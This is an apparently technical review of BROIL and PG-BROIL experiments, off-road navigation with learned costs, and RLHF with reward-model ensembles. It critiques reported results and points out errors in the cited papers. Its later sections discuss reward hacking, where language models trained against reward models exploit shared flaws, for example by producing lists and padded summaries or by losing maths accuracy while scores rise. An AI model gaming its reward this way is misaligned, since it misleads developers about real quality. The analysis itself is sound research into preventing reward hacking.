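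The cart task is a version of CartPole, a standard benchmark in which a cart moves along a track to keep a pole upright. The reward at each step is $b$ times the cart's position, which is zero at the centre of the track and negative to the left. There are seven equally likely values of $b$, from −1 to 0.2 in steps of 0.2. Their mean is −0.4, so positions to the left earn a positive reward on average, but a negative one when $b = 0.2$. Javed and colleagues trained policies for 100 epochs with α = 0.95. As λ fell, the policies' expected return fell and their CVaR improved.

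In the terrain task, a robot modelled as a single point pushes itself towards a goal, subject to drag and random noise. Each step carries a penalty equal to the squared distance to the goal. Each step on gray terrain also adds the uncertain reward described earlier, which averages +5 but has a 5% chance of being −500. At high λ, the robot drove straight through the gray terrain. At λ = 0.45 it partly avoided the terrain, and at low λ it took a longer path that avoided almost all of it.

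Anyone who reproduces this task should know that the printed reward formula has the opposite sign from the text:

$$R(s) = -\left(\lVert s - g \rVert^2 + b \cdot \mathbf{1}_{\text{gray}}\right).$$

Here $g$ is the goal and $b$ takes the values in the penalty table, including −500. The minus sign outside the brackets turns −500 into a bonus of 500 and gives the gray terrain an average penalty of 5 per step. Javed and colleagues describe the terrain as favourable on average with a small chance of being very bad. To match that description, $b$ must be added rather than subtracted.

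The arm task is a modified Reacher, in which a two-joint arm moves its tip to a goal. Inside a red circle, the arm receives a bonus of 2 with probability 0.8, a penalty of 2 with probability 0.1, and no extra reward with probability 0.1. With α = 0.9, the arm entered the circle in fewer episodes as λ fell.

These results are in the expected direction, but the tasks are simpler than they look. In each task, the reward hypotheses differ in a single number, and a policy's risk depends only on its total exposure to that number, measured by how far left the cart stays or how many steps the robot spends on the gray terrain or in the circle. The table gives the value of one unit of exposure.

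| Task | One unit of exposure | Mean | CVaR at the reported α | CVaR at α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | One step at distance 1 to the left | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.14 |
| Terrain | One step on gray | 5 | −500 | −135 |
| Arm | One step in the circle | 1.4 | −2 | −1 |

Under the objective, the value of each unit is λ times the mean plus (1 − λ) times the CVaR. At the reported α, this value is negative when λ is below 0.33 for the cart, 0.99 for the terrain and 0.59 for the arm. On the terrain task at λ = 0.45, it is −273, so training ordinary PPO with a reward of −273 for gray terrain would solve the same problem as PG-BROIL.

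The experiments show that PG-BROIL can train policies with continuous states and unknown dynamics, and that changing λ shifts the trade-off between expected return and tail risk as intended. They do not test hedging between reward hypotheses that fail in different ways, because none of the three tasks has the structure of the two-action example, where the best policy was a mixture that would not be the unique optimum for any single adjusted reward.

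In the cart task, both the mean and the CVaR are proportional to how far left the cart stays, so the efficient frontier is a straight line. The best policy is to stay at the centre for any λ below 1/3 and to go as far left as possible for any λ above it. If training produces policies in between, it probably had not converged after 100 epochs. The reward as described also includes nothing for keeping the pole upright, so a low-λ policy can drop the pole near the centre and still score about zero, which is the best possible score at λ = 0.

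### When the tail is a single hypothesis

In four of the six experiments (the three tasks above and the trash-collecting task described below), the tail contains only the worst hypothesis. On the cart task, for example, each hypothesis has a probability of 14.3%, while the tail covers only 5% of the probability. Replacing CVaR with the minimum would not change the stated objective in these experiments, so they can't show that a tail average is a better pessimistic term than the worst case.

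Javed and colleagues report in an appendix that α had to exceed 0.8 before λ had much effect on behaviour. This is surprising for the tasks with hand-written distributions. As the last column of the table shows, exposure still lowers the CVaR at α = 0.8, and the blended value of a unit of exposure is negative on all three tasks at λ = 0.2. A well-trained policy should therefore still avoid the risk. If the observation applies to these tasks, the cause is the training, not the objective.

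A more direct test would draw several hundred posterior samples, then train one set of policies with CVaR and another with the minimum at the same values of λ. With this many samples, the worst is often an outlier, so averaging over the tail should help.

### Collecting trash

In TrashBot, a robot moves around a white area with a gray boundary and picks up trash. A new piece appears at random whenever the robot collects one. One author drove the robot by remote control to make three pairs of demonstrations meant to show that picking up trash is good and entering the gray region is bad. The reward hypotheses are linear in three binary features: being in the gray region, being in the white region, and picking up trash.

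Javed and colleagues compared PG-BROIL with five methods:

- Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrated actions.
- GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) trains the policy to fool a classifier that tries to tell its behaviour from the demonstrator's.
- RAIL, the method of Santara and colleagues, is a version of GAIL that also reduces tail risk across trajectories.
- Preference-based reinforcement learning (PBRL) fits the single most likely reward function to the preferences and optimizes it.
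- Bayesian REX, as used here, optimizes the mean reward under the posterior.

The table gives average results for TrashBot and for a second version of the arm task, discussed below. The ± values are one standard deviation.

| Method | Trash collected | Steps in gray region | Arm: steps in uncertain region | Arm: steps at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 ± 1.8 | 2.7 ± 6.2 | 11.3 ± 27.4 | 39.9 ± 62.3 |
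| GAIL | 2.2 ± 1.5 | 3.7 ± 9.9 | 2.3 ± 1.7 | 5.1 ± 13.0 |
| RAIL | 1.1 ± 1.2 | 2.2 ± 6.9 | 2.1 ± 1.2 | 4.6 ± 27.0 |
| PBRL | 2.6 ± 1.5 | 1.2 ± 2.7 | 28.4 ± 37.7 | 16.8 ± 30.4 |
| Bayesian REX | 1.6 ± 1.3 | 1.2 ± 1.7 | 13.5 ± 35.0 | 94.5 ± 70.1 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 ± 0.5 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 1.7 ± 7.2 | 102.0 ± 60.5 |

On TrashBot, PG-BROIL collected more than twice as much trash as the best alternative. The results are averages over ten random seeds, with 100 test episodes of 100 steps for each seed.

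Javed and colleagues explain each failure separately. Behavioural cloning could not resolve ambiguities in the demonstrations. In one demonstration the robot circled a piece of trash without picking it up, and the cloned policy did the same. Behavioural cloning, GAIL and RAIL received only the preferred trajectory from each pair, so they had three examples and no information about what to avoid. RAIL also guards against bad outcomes that arise by chance under a single reward, which does not help when the reward is uncertain. PBRL's reward gave a large weight to trash and a small positive weight to being in the white region, and its policy mostly stayed in the white region. The posterior mean gave roughly equal weight to trash and the white region, so the Bayesian REX policy wandered across the whole white region and sometimes slid over the edge. PG-BROIL's posterior included many hypotheses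 with a negative weight on the white region. Staying there brings no reward under those hypotheses, so the robot has to collect trash.

Bayesian REX is the most informative comparison because, like PG-BROIL at λ = 1, it optimizes the posterior mean. The tail term therefore accounts for most of the gap between 1.6 and 8.4 pieces, though it may have helped for a reason that has little to do with caution.

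Suppose the white and gray regions cover the whole area and every episode lasts 100 steps. Then each step is in one region or the other, and the return under weights $w_W$, $w_G$ and $w_T$ for white, gray and trash is

$$100\,w_W + (w_G - w_W)\,G + w_T\,T,$$

where $G$ is the number of steps in the gray region and $T$ is the number of pieces collected. The first term is the same for every policy. As long as the trash weight is positive and gray is worse than white, the best behaviour is to collect trash and stay off the gray, whatever the white weight is. PBRL, Bayesian REX and PG-BROIL then all have nearly the same ideal policy. The baselines failed to find it, and Javed and colleagues themselves describe PBRL's policy as stuck in a local optimum.

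The constant term affects which hypothesis forms the tail. The absolute values of the weights sum to 1, so eight pieces of trash add at most 8 to the return, while changing the white weight by 0.1 changes it by 10. The worst hypothesis will therefore usually be the one with the most negative white weight. On the one seed that Javed and colleagues analysed, the white and trash weights had a correlation of −0.46, so the worst hypothesis probably gave trash a larger weight than most of the others did. At λ = 0.8, it counts for 24% of the objective and each of the other 19 hypotheses for 4%. PG-BROIL may therefore have succeeded because the tail term happened to favour a reward that was easier to learn from.

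Removing the white feature would test this explanation. Optimizing the margin over the demonstrator would also test it, because the margin cancels the constant. If Bayesian REX then collected as much trash as PG-BROIL, the original gap would be weak evidence about the effect of hedging.

An appendix reports a different result for PG-BROIL on this task of 9.20 ± 2.19 pieces of trash and 2.04 ± 5.94 steps in the gray region. That run cannot be one of the ten behind the main result, because a single run with 2.04 gray steps would bring the average of ten to at least 0.2, and the main table reports 0.1. PG-BROIL has the advantage in trash in both tables, but it has the advantage in avoiding the gray region only in the main table, since 2.04 steps is worse than the 1.2 of PBRL and Bayesian REX.

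In the same appendix, GAIL was also trained with 82 times as many environment steps. It then collected 3.32 pieces of trash and spent 0.35 steps in the gray region, compared with 2.27 pieces and 5.08 steps with the original amount of training. Javed and colleagues say that extra training did not consistently improve both measures, but both improved at each increase they list. GAIL still collected far less trash than PG-BROIL, so comparing the two with equal training is unfair to GAIL mainly on time spent in the gray region.

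### A robot arm in a changed layout

The second arm experiment is the closest to the problem BROIL was designed for. Javed and colleagues trained a separate agent, saved its policy after each of 100 episodes, and selected six demonstrations of clearly different quality. They ranked these by the true reward and paired neighbours, which gave five preferences. In the demonstrations, the uncertain region was far from both the arm and the goal, but during training and testing the goal moved around and the region was sometimes in the way.

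The posterior mean and the most likely reward both happened to favour the region, so Bayesian REX and PBRL often entered it. PG-BROIL, with α = 0.9 and λ = 0.15, spent an average of 1.7 steps there, compared with 13.5 for Bayesian REX, and it spent slightly more time at the target. GAIL and RAIL also kept out of the region, but only because they hardly moved towards the target.

These averages come from three seeds, with 100 test episodes of 200 steps per seed. Even if all 300 episodes were independent, the difference of 7.5 steps at the target would have a standard error of about 5, so PG-BROIL and Bayesian REX are about equally good at reaching it. Under the same assumption, the difference of 11.8 steps in the region would be large compared with its standard error of about 2. However, the episodes are not independent because they come from only three training runs per method, and one poor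 run could account for much of the gap.

The test also counts every step in the region as a fault, although the demonstrations contained no evidence that the region was harmful. In the version with the hand-written distribution, the region was beneficial with probability 0.8. If it had been beneficial here too, Bayesian REX would have gained by visiting it. The result shows that PG-BROIL avoids what it is unsure about, as intended with a low λ. The experiment does not specify the region's true reward, so it cannot show whether avoiding the region was the right decision.

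### Boxing

The score in Atari Boxing is the number of hits the agent lands minus the number it takes. Javed and colleagues trained an agent for only five epochs, recorded four games and ranked them by score, which gave three preferences between games adjacent in the ranking. The features were hitting the opponent, being hit, and staying away from the opponent.

PG-BROIL scored 23.9 ± 13.5 with α = 0.9 and λ = 0.3, while the five baselines scored between −15.0 and 1.7. According to Javed and colleagues, both the mean reward and the most likely reward put a high weight on landing hits, so policies trained on them stayed close to the opponent regardless of the risk of being hit. PG-BROIL also had to do well under hypotheses that penalized being hit.

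This is the best evidence that guarding against several rewards can improve performance on the true one, because the game's designers defined the score. The gap is large compared with the spread, although the result again comes from three seeds.

### What the comparisons leave untested

Javed and colleagues report the best λ they found, which was 0.8 for TrashBot and 0.3 for Boxing. Luck in that choice probably matters little for TrashBot. If six values of λ performed equally well and the standard deviation of 0.5 is between seeds, the best of the six would beat their average by only about 0.2 pieces. However, a user who doesn't know the true reward can't choose λ this way. The two values are also far apart, so neither paper offers a default that a user could apply to a new task.

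The features were also unusually convenient. Two of the three features in TrashBot, and both features in the arm task, are the quantities reported in the results table. In Boxing, the true score is exactly the hitting feature minus the feature for being hit. The posterior could therefore always assign probability to the true reward, and the hard part of reward learning, choosing the features, was done by hand. None of the experiments tests how PG-BROIL behaves when the features omit something that affects the true reward. Javed and colleagues mention learning from raw pixels as future work.

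### Off-road driving

Neither founding paper reports a driving experiment, though Brown and colleagues name driving, along with medicine, as a field where it makes sense to optimize CVaR alone. Two off-road driving studies each use part of the method. One has a Bayesian distribution over rewards but does not use CVaR, and the other applies CVaR on a real vehicle without a Bayesian posterior.

Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, simulated a ground robot in a village with grass, asphalt and mud. A person drove it almost entirely on asphalt, in an area without mud. Each terrain's reward weight could be −2, −1, 0 or 1, which gives 64 reward functions, few enough to compute every posterior probability directly. If the entropy of a terrain's weight, a measure of uncertainty scaled from 0 to 1, reaches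 a threshold, the robot uses the lowest possible value. Otherwise it uses the posterior mean.

They ran two versions, one with a nearly uniform prior and one with a prior that encoded preferences between terrains, and compared both with maximum-entropy IRL on three routes. The table shows the share of each route in mud and the path length, averaged over five runs.

| Route | Maximum-entropy IRL | Uniform prior | Informed prior |
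|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31%, length 327 | 21%, length 336 | 6%, length 343 |
| 2 | 17%, length 267 | 0%, length 436 | 0%, length 431 |
| 3 | 90%, length 465 | 0%, length 455 | 0%, length 493 |

The Bayesian robot avoided mud completely on two of the three routes, though its path was about 60% longer on the second. But the rule for uncertain terrain never took effect, because Ellis and colleagues set the entropy threshold at 0.99 and the highest entropy they report is 0.981, for mud under the uniform prior. Every weight was therefore a posterior mean, so the experiment compares two risk-neutral planners.

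The two methods differ largely because they make different assumptions about terrain they have never seen. Maximum-entropy IRL left the mud weight at its starting value of zero, which is higher than the −0.304 it learned for grass. The Bayesian method's four allowed values average −0.5, so under a uniform prior a terrain with no data starts with a negative expected weight, and the final weight for mud was −0.687. If the allowed values had been −1 to 2, an unseen terrain would have started at +0.5.

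Ellis and colleagues note that a threshold of 0.95 would have set both grass and mud to −2 in the uniform version. Entropy is also a crude trigger for caution, because it ignores how bad the possibilities are. A weight that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has the same entropy as one that is equally likely to be −2 or 1, but only the second is dangerous. CVaR distinguishes the two. (The printed entropy formula divides by the logarithm of 64, which would cap the result at one third. The reported values imply division by the logarithm of 4.)

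Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation*, trained 16 neural networks on about an hour of human driving and used them to drive a real all-terrain vehicle. Each network turns lidar measurements into a map of the cost of driving over each half-metre cell. The vehicle combines the 16 predictions for each cell into one cost, then plans a route through the resulting map. They tested three ways of combining the predictions: the average of the highest-cost 10%, the plain average, and the average of the lowest-cost 10%, which is deliberately optimistic.

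On a 1.6 km course with slopes and tall grass, a safety driver intervened seven times for a baseline that treats tall objects as obstacles. The driver intervened four times with the cautious setting, three times with the risk-neutral setting, which uses the plain average, and four times with the optimistic setting. The reported 57% drop in interventions, from seven to three, therefore comes from the risk-neutral setting. So does the other main result, a 44% improvement in reproducing expert paths. Learning the costs from demonstrations may have helped, but there is no sign that caution reduced interventions further. The counts are also very small. If two systems needed help equally often, ten interventions would split at least as unevenly as seven to three about a third of the time.

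With the cautious setting, the vehicle went around patches of moderately tall grass and covered 1,592 m at 3.14 m/s, compared with 1,498 m at 3.29 m/s with the plain average. It drove through taller grass with the optimistic setting. Triest and colleagues regard the choice of risk level as an open problem.

Their calculation takes the tail in each cell separately, whereas BROIL takes it over the cost of the whole route. Suppose one of two networks assigns a cost of 10 to grass and 0 to slopes, and the other does the reverse. A route that crosses one patch of grass and one slope costs 10 according to either network, but taking the worst prediction in each cell gives 20. The cell-by-cell version is always at least as pessimistic as the route-level version and can be much more so. It is also much simpler to plan with, because it produces a single map.

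The other difference is that an ensemble measures disagreement between training runs, not uncertainty about the reward. When Triest and colleagues used linear cost functions instead of deep networks, changing the risk level left the maps almost unchanged, presumably because the linear models had all converged to nearly the same answer. The demonstrations were still just as ambiguous, and a Bayesian posterior over the same linear weights could still have been wide. If the models in an ensemble assign similar costs to terrain that no demonstration covers, that is not evidence that the terrain is safe.

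*Velociraptor* (Triest et al., 2024), a later off-road system, used visual foundation models (large pretrained image networks) and about forty minutes of expert driving. It needed no human labels and outperformed several baselines on real terrain.

### Driving risk that does not come from the reward

Driving research often uses CVaR, but usually to account for uncertainty about what will happen on the road, under an agreed objective. In *Risk-Aware Off-Road Navigation via a Learned Speed Distribution Map*, Cai, Everett and colleagues (2022) learned how fast a vehicle can cross each kind of terrain and built the CVaR of that speed into the cost map. They treated the vehicle's performance as uncertain but assumed that faster is better. In a detailed simulation, their system raised the navigation success rate by 30%.

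For road driving, *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) maximizes the CVaR of returns that vary because other road users behave unpredictably. It also trains an ensemble of networks to estimate how reliable the learned policy is.

*Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* tests CVaR over a posterior on the dynamics rather than the reward. In one experiment, an agent learns to mimic an expert in Frozen Lake, a small gridworld with slippery ice, and the training is repeated 50 times. In one set of results, the average loss fell from 33.9 with the risk-neutral objective to 32.9 with CVaR at a tail level of 0.9, and the loss varied much less between repetitions. CVaR improved the average as well as the tail, probably because the risk-neutral agent relied too heavily on a poor estimate of the dynamics. The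 same could happen with a reward posterior built from very few demonstrations, although the PG-BROIL experiments do not isolate this effect.

### A reward posterior for larger problems

One obstacle to applying BROIL to driving is obtaining the posterior in the first place, because Bayesian IRL has to solve a planning problem for every proposed reward. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by working backwards. They train a network to represent a distribution over optimal action values $Q^*$ instead of rewards. Each set of action values implies a reward directly:

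$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right].$$

QVIRL learns a distribution over $Q^*$ because computing a reward from $Q^*$ takes one step, whereas computing $Q^*$ from a reward requires planning. It fits this distribution to the demonstrations while keeping it close to the prior over rewards. Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL on gridworlds, a simulated lunar lander, two Atari games and the Highway Environment, a driving simulator. They also evaluated whether the posterior helps produce risk-sensitive policies, and they name CVaR as one possible criterion.

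QVIRL could supply PG-BROIL with reward samples for problems where MCMC takes too long, but its approximations matter more for the tail than for the mean. The implied rewards have a Gaussian distribution, which is symmetric with thin tails. In the cleaning example, the pattern's weight is 0 with probability 0.95 and −15 with probability 0.05. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation averages −7.5 over its worst 5%, half the true value of −15. Bajgar and colleagues mention a transformation that would allow skewed distributions.

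The posterior is also learned only from the states that appear in training, so they recommend adding data from outside the demonstrations, such as trajectories from the learner's own policy. A driving system that planned for tail risk would need such data most for situations that the human drivers never encountered.

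## Fine-tuning language models against several reward models

Developers who train language models on human preferences face the same uncertainty about the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a neural network called a reward model learns to score responses so that the preferred ones score higher. Training usually maximizes the same Bradley–Terry likelihood that Bayesian REX uses. Developers then train the language model to write responses that score well:

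$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \eta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually the language model before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's response probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\eta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized.

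The language model is the policy, and each token it writes extends the text. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that the transitions are therefore deterministic and the reward is uncertain. BROIL also assumes that the uncertainty is in the reward.

Fine-tuning a language model against a single reward model tends to produce responses that the reward model overrates. The score keeps rising while the real quality falls, which researchers call overoptimization or reward hacking. One defence is to train several reward models and use them roughly as BROIL uses samples from a reward posterior.

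### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$ that an ensemble of reward models gives to one response: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a constant $c$ times the variance of the scores. The variance term penalizes responses on which the reward models disagree.

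They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. In place of human judges, a much larger "gold" reward model labelled the training comparisons and scored the finished policies. In one version, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

In best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score, the ensembles beat single reward models by about 30% with clean labels and up to 75% with noisy ones. Neither the minimum nor the variance penalty led to overoptimization, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

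Hahami and colleagues show that all three rules approximate the entropic risk measure, which Javed and colleagues tried in place of CVaR. The mean and the minimum are its two limits, and the variance penalty equals it when rewards are Gaussian. For other distributions, the variance penalty can produce a score below the lowest reward. If eight reward models score a response at 1 and two score it at −1, the mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64. With $c = 3$, the penalized score is $0.6 - 3 \times 0.64 = -1.32$, which is below the lowest score of −1.

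### Mixing a nominal reward with the minimum

The closest match to BROIL's objective comes from Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*. They maximize

$$\lambda\, J(\pi, \hat r) + (1-\lambda) \min_i J(\pi, r_i),$$

where $J(\pi, r)$ is the policy's average reward under $r$, minus the KL penalty, and $\hat r$ is a "nominal" reward, meant as the best single estimate. As in BROIL, $\lambda = 1$ ignores risk.

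Yan and colleagues take the nominal reward $\hat r$ for each response from whichever of their five reward models has the smallest standard deviation for that response. If $\hat r$ were instead the mean of the ensemble, their objective would be BROIL's objective for absolute return, with a KL penalty added and α high enough for the tail to contain only the worst hypothesis. Because the five models are equally weighted, any α of 0.8 or more would meet this condition.

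The printed objective also differs from the description of the experiments. It applies the minimum to the policy's average reward, whereas Yan and colleagues' discussion describes taking the lowest score for each response, which narrows the range of rewards. The printed objective would not narrow the range this way, because at λ = 0 it uses one reward model's scores for every response.

| | BROIL | Yan and colleagues, equation | Yan and colleagues, experiments as described |
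|---|---|---|---|
| First term | Mean over hypotheses | Nominal reward | Nominal reward |
| Second term | CVaR of the policy's return | Lowest average reward under any one model | Average of each response's lowest score |
| Hypotheses | Posterior samples or a hand-written list | Five output heads on one network | Five output heads on one network |
| Tie to existing behaviour | Optional margin over the demonstrator | KL penalty | KL penalty |

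### Risk per response and risk per policy

Suppose there are two equally common prompts and two equally likely reward models. For each prompt, the language model can give a plain answer or a detailed one.

| Prompt | Answer | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | Detailed | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Plain | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | Detailed | 0 | 10 | 0 |

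Taking the minimum for each response gives 4 for plain answers and 0 for detailed ones, so the language model learns to write plain answers. Its average reward is then 4 under either reward model, whereas it would be 5 if the model always wrote detailed answers. BROIL at $\lambda = 0$ with a high α judges each policy by the lower of its two averages, so it selects detailed answers.

If the two scores of the detailed answer to prompt 2 are swapped, that answer also scores 10 under the first reward model and 0 under the second. A policy that always writes detailed answers then averages 10 under the first model and 0 under the second, so the policy-level minimum selects plain answers. The per-response minimum doesn't change, because it discards which reward model gave the low score, and so it treats risks that offset each other the same as risks that add up.

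If we add the mean with weight $\lambda$, the per-response rule selects detailed answers only above $\lambda = 0.8$ in both cases. The policy-level rule selects them at every $\lambda$ in the first case and only above 0.8 in the second. As with the off-road vehicle's cell-by-cell costs, the per-response rule is always at least as pessimistic as the policy-level rule.

Neither rule is right for every use. In the first case, always writing detailed answers gives half the prompts an answer worth 0, whichever reward model is correct. That may be acceptable for drafting emails but not for medical questions, where a good answer to one person doesn't make up for a bad answer to another. BROIL's objective can't account for this, because it averages over prompts before measuring risk.

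Both rules score every response under every reward model, so saving computation is not a strong reason to choose the per-response rule. The policy-level rule also averages the scores over each batch and reweights the reward models, as PG-BROIL does. The per-response rule is easier to add to existing software because it produces one ordinary reward for each response.

### Reward models and posterior samples

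The reward models that Coste and colleagues trained differ only in their random seeds, so they are not posterior samples. Their disagreement reflects differences between training runs, as it does for the off-road vehicle's 16 networks.

Yan and colleagues call their ensemble Bayesian, but it isn't a posterior either. The five heads share a base network, and each trains on a different fifth of the data. Each head outputs a mean $m$ and a standard deviation $s$, and training draws a score from that Gaussian and penalizes its squared distance from a target $t$. The expected penalty is

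$$(m - t)^2 + s^2,$$

which is smallest at $s = 0$ for every response, however ambiguous the preferences are. Yan and colleagues interpret a small $s$ as confidence because further training makes it smaller. At best, $s$ indicates how familiar a response is.

### A KL penalty is not a margin

The KL penalty and the margin over the demonstrator both favour staying close to existing behaviour, but the KL penalty also applies to changes that don't affect reward. Suppose the reference model opens half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and every reward model gives both openings the same score. A trained model that always writes "Sure" has a KL divergence of $\log 2$, or about 0.69, from the reference model, although its margin over the reference model is zero under every reward model.

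The KL penalty also allows a new policy to do worse than the reference model under one of the reward models. Suppose the reference model averages 2 under one reward model and 6 under the other, while a new policy averages 3 under both. The new policy has the higher minimum, so training would select it as long as its KL penalty is below 1. Its margins over the reference model are 1 and −3, so a planner that maximizes the worst margin would keep the reference model.

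Subtracting a reference score also cancels the arbitrary constants that preferences leave undetermined, which in RLHF can differ from prompt to prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, note that these constants, if left in, make the minimum and median across reward models meaningless. They add a small training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, warns that the constants can also make an ensemble appear to disagree more than it does.

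### What the mixture achieved

Yan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct with PPO for 800 steps at six values of λ and tested the resulting models on 16 benchmarks. The table gives, in per cent, the average over the 15 benchmarks scored by accuracy and the result on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

| λ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | Before PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
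| Average of 15 benchmarks | 64.0 | 64.0 | 64.1 | 63.9 | 63.7 | 63.0 | 62.8 |
| GSM8K | 35.7 | 35.7 | 36.2 | 36.4 | 33.9 | 31.5 | 33.2 |

They report that accuracy rose by 2.42% at $\lambda = 0.4$ and 2.03% at $\lambda = 0.6$, compared with $\lambda = 1$. These figures are close to the average relative improvements. The gains in percentage points are 1.1 and 0.9, and GSM8K accounts for nearly a third of the 1.1-point gain. Using the minimum alone gains 1.0 points, so the results support some caution but give little reason to prefer a mixture to the minimum.

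Differences this small may also be noise. On EQ-Bench, the remaining benchmark, the same pre-PPO model scores 61.7 in the 200-step table and 64.9 in the 800-step table. That gap is as large as the spread across λ at 800 steps. The benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, and none measures which responses people prefer.

The minimum may also help by weakening the training signal. Yan and colleagues tried random rewards, drawing each head's score independently from a standard normal distribution. Performance fell less with the minimum of these scores than with ordinary random scores, and least with a constant reward. The minimum of five such scores varies about a third less than a single score, so part of its benefit may come from changing the language model less. A run at $\lambda = 1$ with a stronger KL penalty would test this. Coste and colleagues made that kind of comparison, and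 their cautious rules matched or beat a single reward model at every KL penalty they tried.

### Related objectives since 2024

As of October 2026, no published work appears to have trained a language model on BROIL's objective, which takes the policy's average return under each reward hypothesis and combines the mean and CVaR of those averages. Several methods share parts of this objective.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to fit the preference data while minimizing a policy-level margin, the policy's average score relative to a reference policy's. This corresponds to the worst-case margin of Syed, Bowling and Schapire, with the candidate rewards restricted by how well they fit the data.

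*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) optimizes a policy for the worst-case reward function among those with a given correlation to the learned one. It tries correlations from 0.1 to 0.9 in each of several environments, including an RLHF task. For its worst-case evaluation, it rescales rewards to have mean zero and variance one under the reference policy. The zero mean makes the policy's average reward equal its margin over the reference policy, and the unit variance puts the candidate reward functions on a common scale.

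*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares the policy with the best policy for each plausible reward distribution rather than with one fixed reference. A distribution under which every policy does badly then has little influence, because even the best policy scores little better than the others.

Other methods apply caution to each response. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the reward during PPO. A penalty weight of 10 worked best, a weight of zero behaved roughly like a standard reward model, and a weight of 50 prevented the language model from learning a stable strategy. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) learns a distribution of rewards for each response and proposes using it for risk-aware training. However, quantile regression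 estimates the spread of the labels, some of which would remain no matter how much data one collected.

*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) and *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) optimize CVaR over the language model's outputs under a given reward model, so they address risk from chance in the outputs rather than from uncertainty about the reward.

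### When every reward model makes the same mistake

The main objection to all these ensembles is that their members may share an error. Suppose reward model $i$ gives a policy an average score of $\rho^* + B + e_i$, where $\rho^*$ is the true average reward, $B$ is an error common to all the models, and $e_i$ is the model's own error. BROIL's objective is then

$$\rho^* + B + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[e] + (1-\lambda)\, \text{CVaR}_\alpha[e].$$

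The objective includes the full shared error $B$ at every λ and α, so a policy gains as much from increasing $B$ as from increasing the true reward.

When reward models share an error, ranking answers by their lowest score can favor the wrong answer more strongly than ranking by the mean. Suppose a padded answer has a true reward of 2, but two reward models both overrate it by 3, with individual errors of ±0.2. A concise answer has a true reward of 4, with no shared error and individual errors of ±1. The padded answer leads by 5 to 4 on the mean and by 4.8 to 3 on the minimum. Its lead is larger on the minimum because the two models' scores differ less for the padded answer than for the concise one.

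Eisenstein and colleagues found shared errors of this kind in practice. They trained reward models on human preferences for two tasks and on labels of factual consistency for a third. In the helpfulness task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data were lists. After the language model was trained against an ensemble of five reward models, about half of its responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length in a summarization task, but in the factual-consistency task they became shorter and left out numbers. Policies trained on individual reward models showed the same tendencies.

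The difference in evidence helps explain why Coste and colleagues were more optimistic. They evaluated the final results with another reward model, so exploiting a weakness it shared with the ensemble would have counted as an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues also used a large reward model trained on the same data to judge outputs, but they added a separately trained language model as a second judge, which revealed more reward hacking. They also found that taking the minimum score worked worse overall than the other ways of combining scores, although cautious rules did slightly better than the mean with smaller reward models on one task.

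The ensemble of Yan and colleagues is especially prone to shared errors because the targets for all five heads come from the same first-stage reward model. Each head therefore learns that model's systematic mistakes. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't fully prevent reward hacking if all the heads fail in similar ways.

### More diverse ensembles

The most direct way to address this is to make the reward models differ more. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five networks with different seeds and fine-tuned each five times. All 25 reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data, but on both preference tasks, two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

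In best-of-$n$ sampling for summaries, the summaries chosen by an ensemble of reward models with different pretraining seeds beat the starting model's 90% of the time, as judged by a large reward model. The win rate was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared one pretrained network and averaged 85.3% for single reward models. Diversity helped, but the lists and long summaries came from the more diverse ensemble.

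Using different model families may not be enough either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the judgments of four language models from different families. Accuracy on GSM8K rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the average judgment kept improving. This is not a clean test of whether diversity helps, because one of the four judges was the model being trained, and using the lowest judgment instead of the average might have given a different result.

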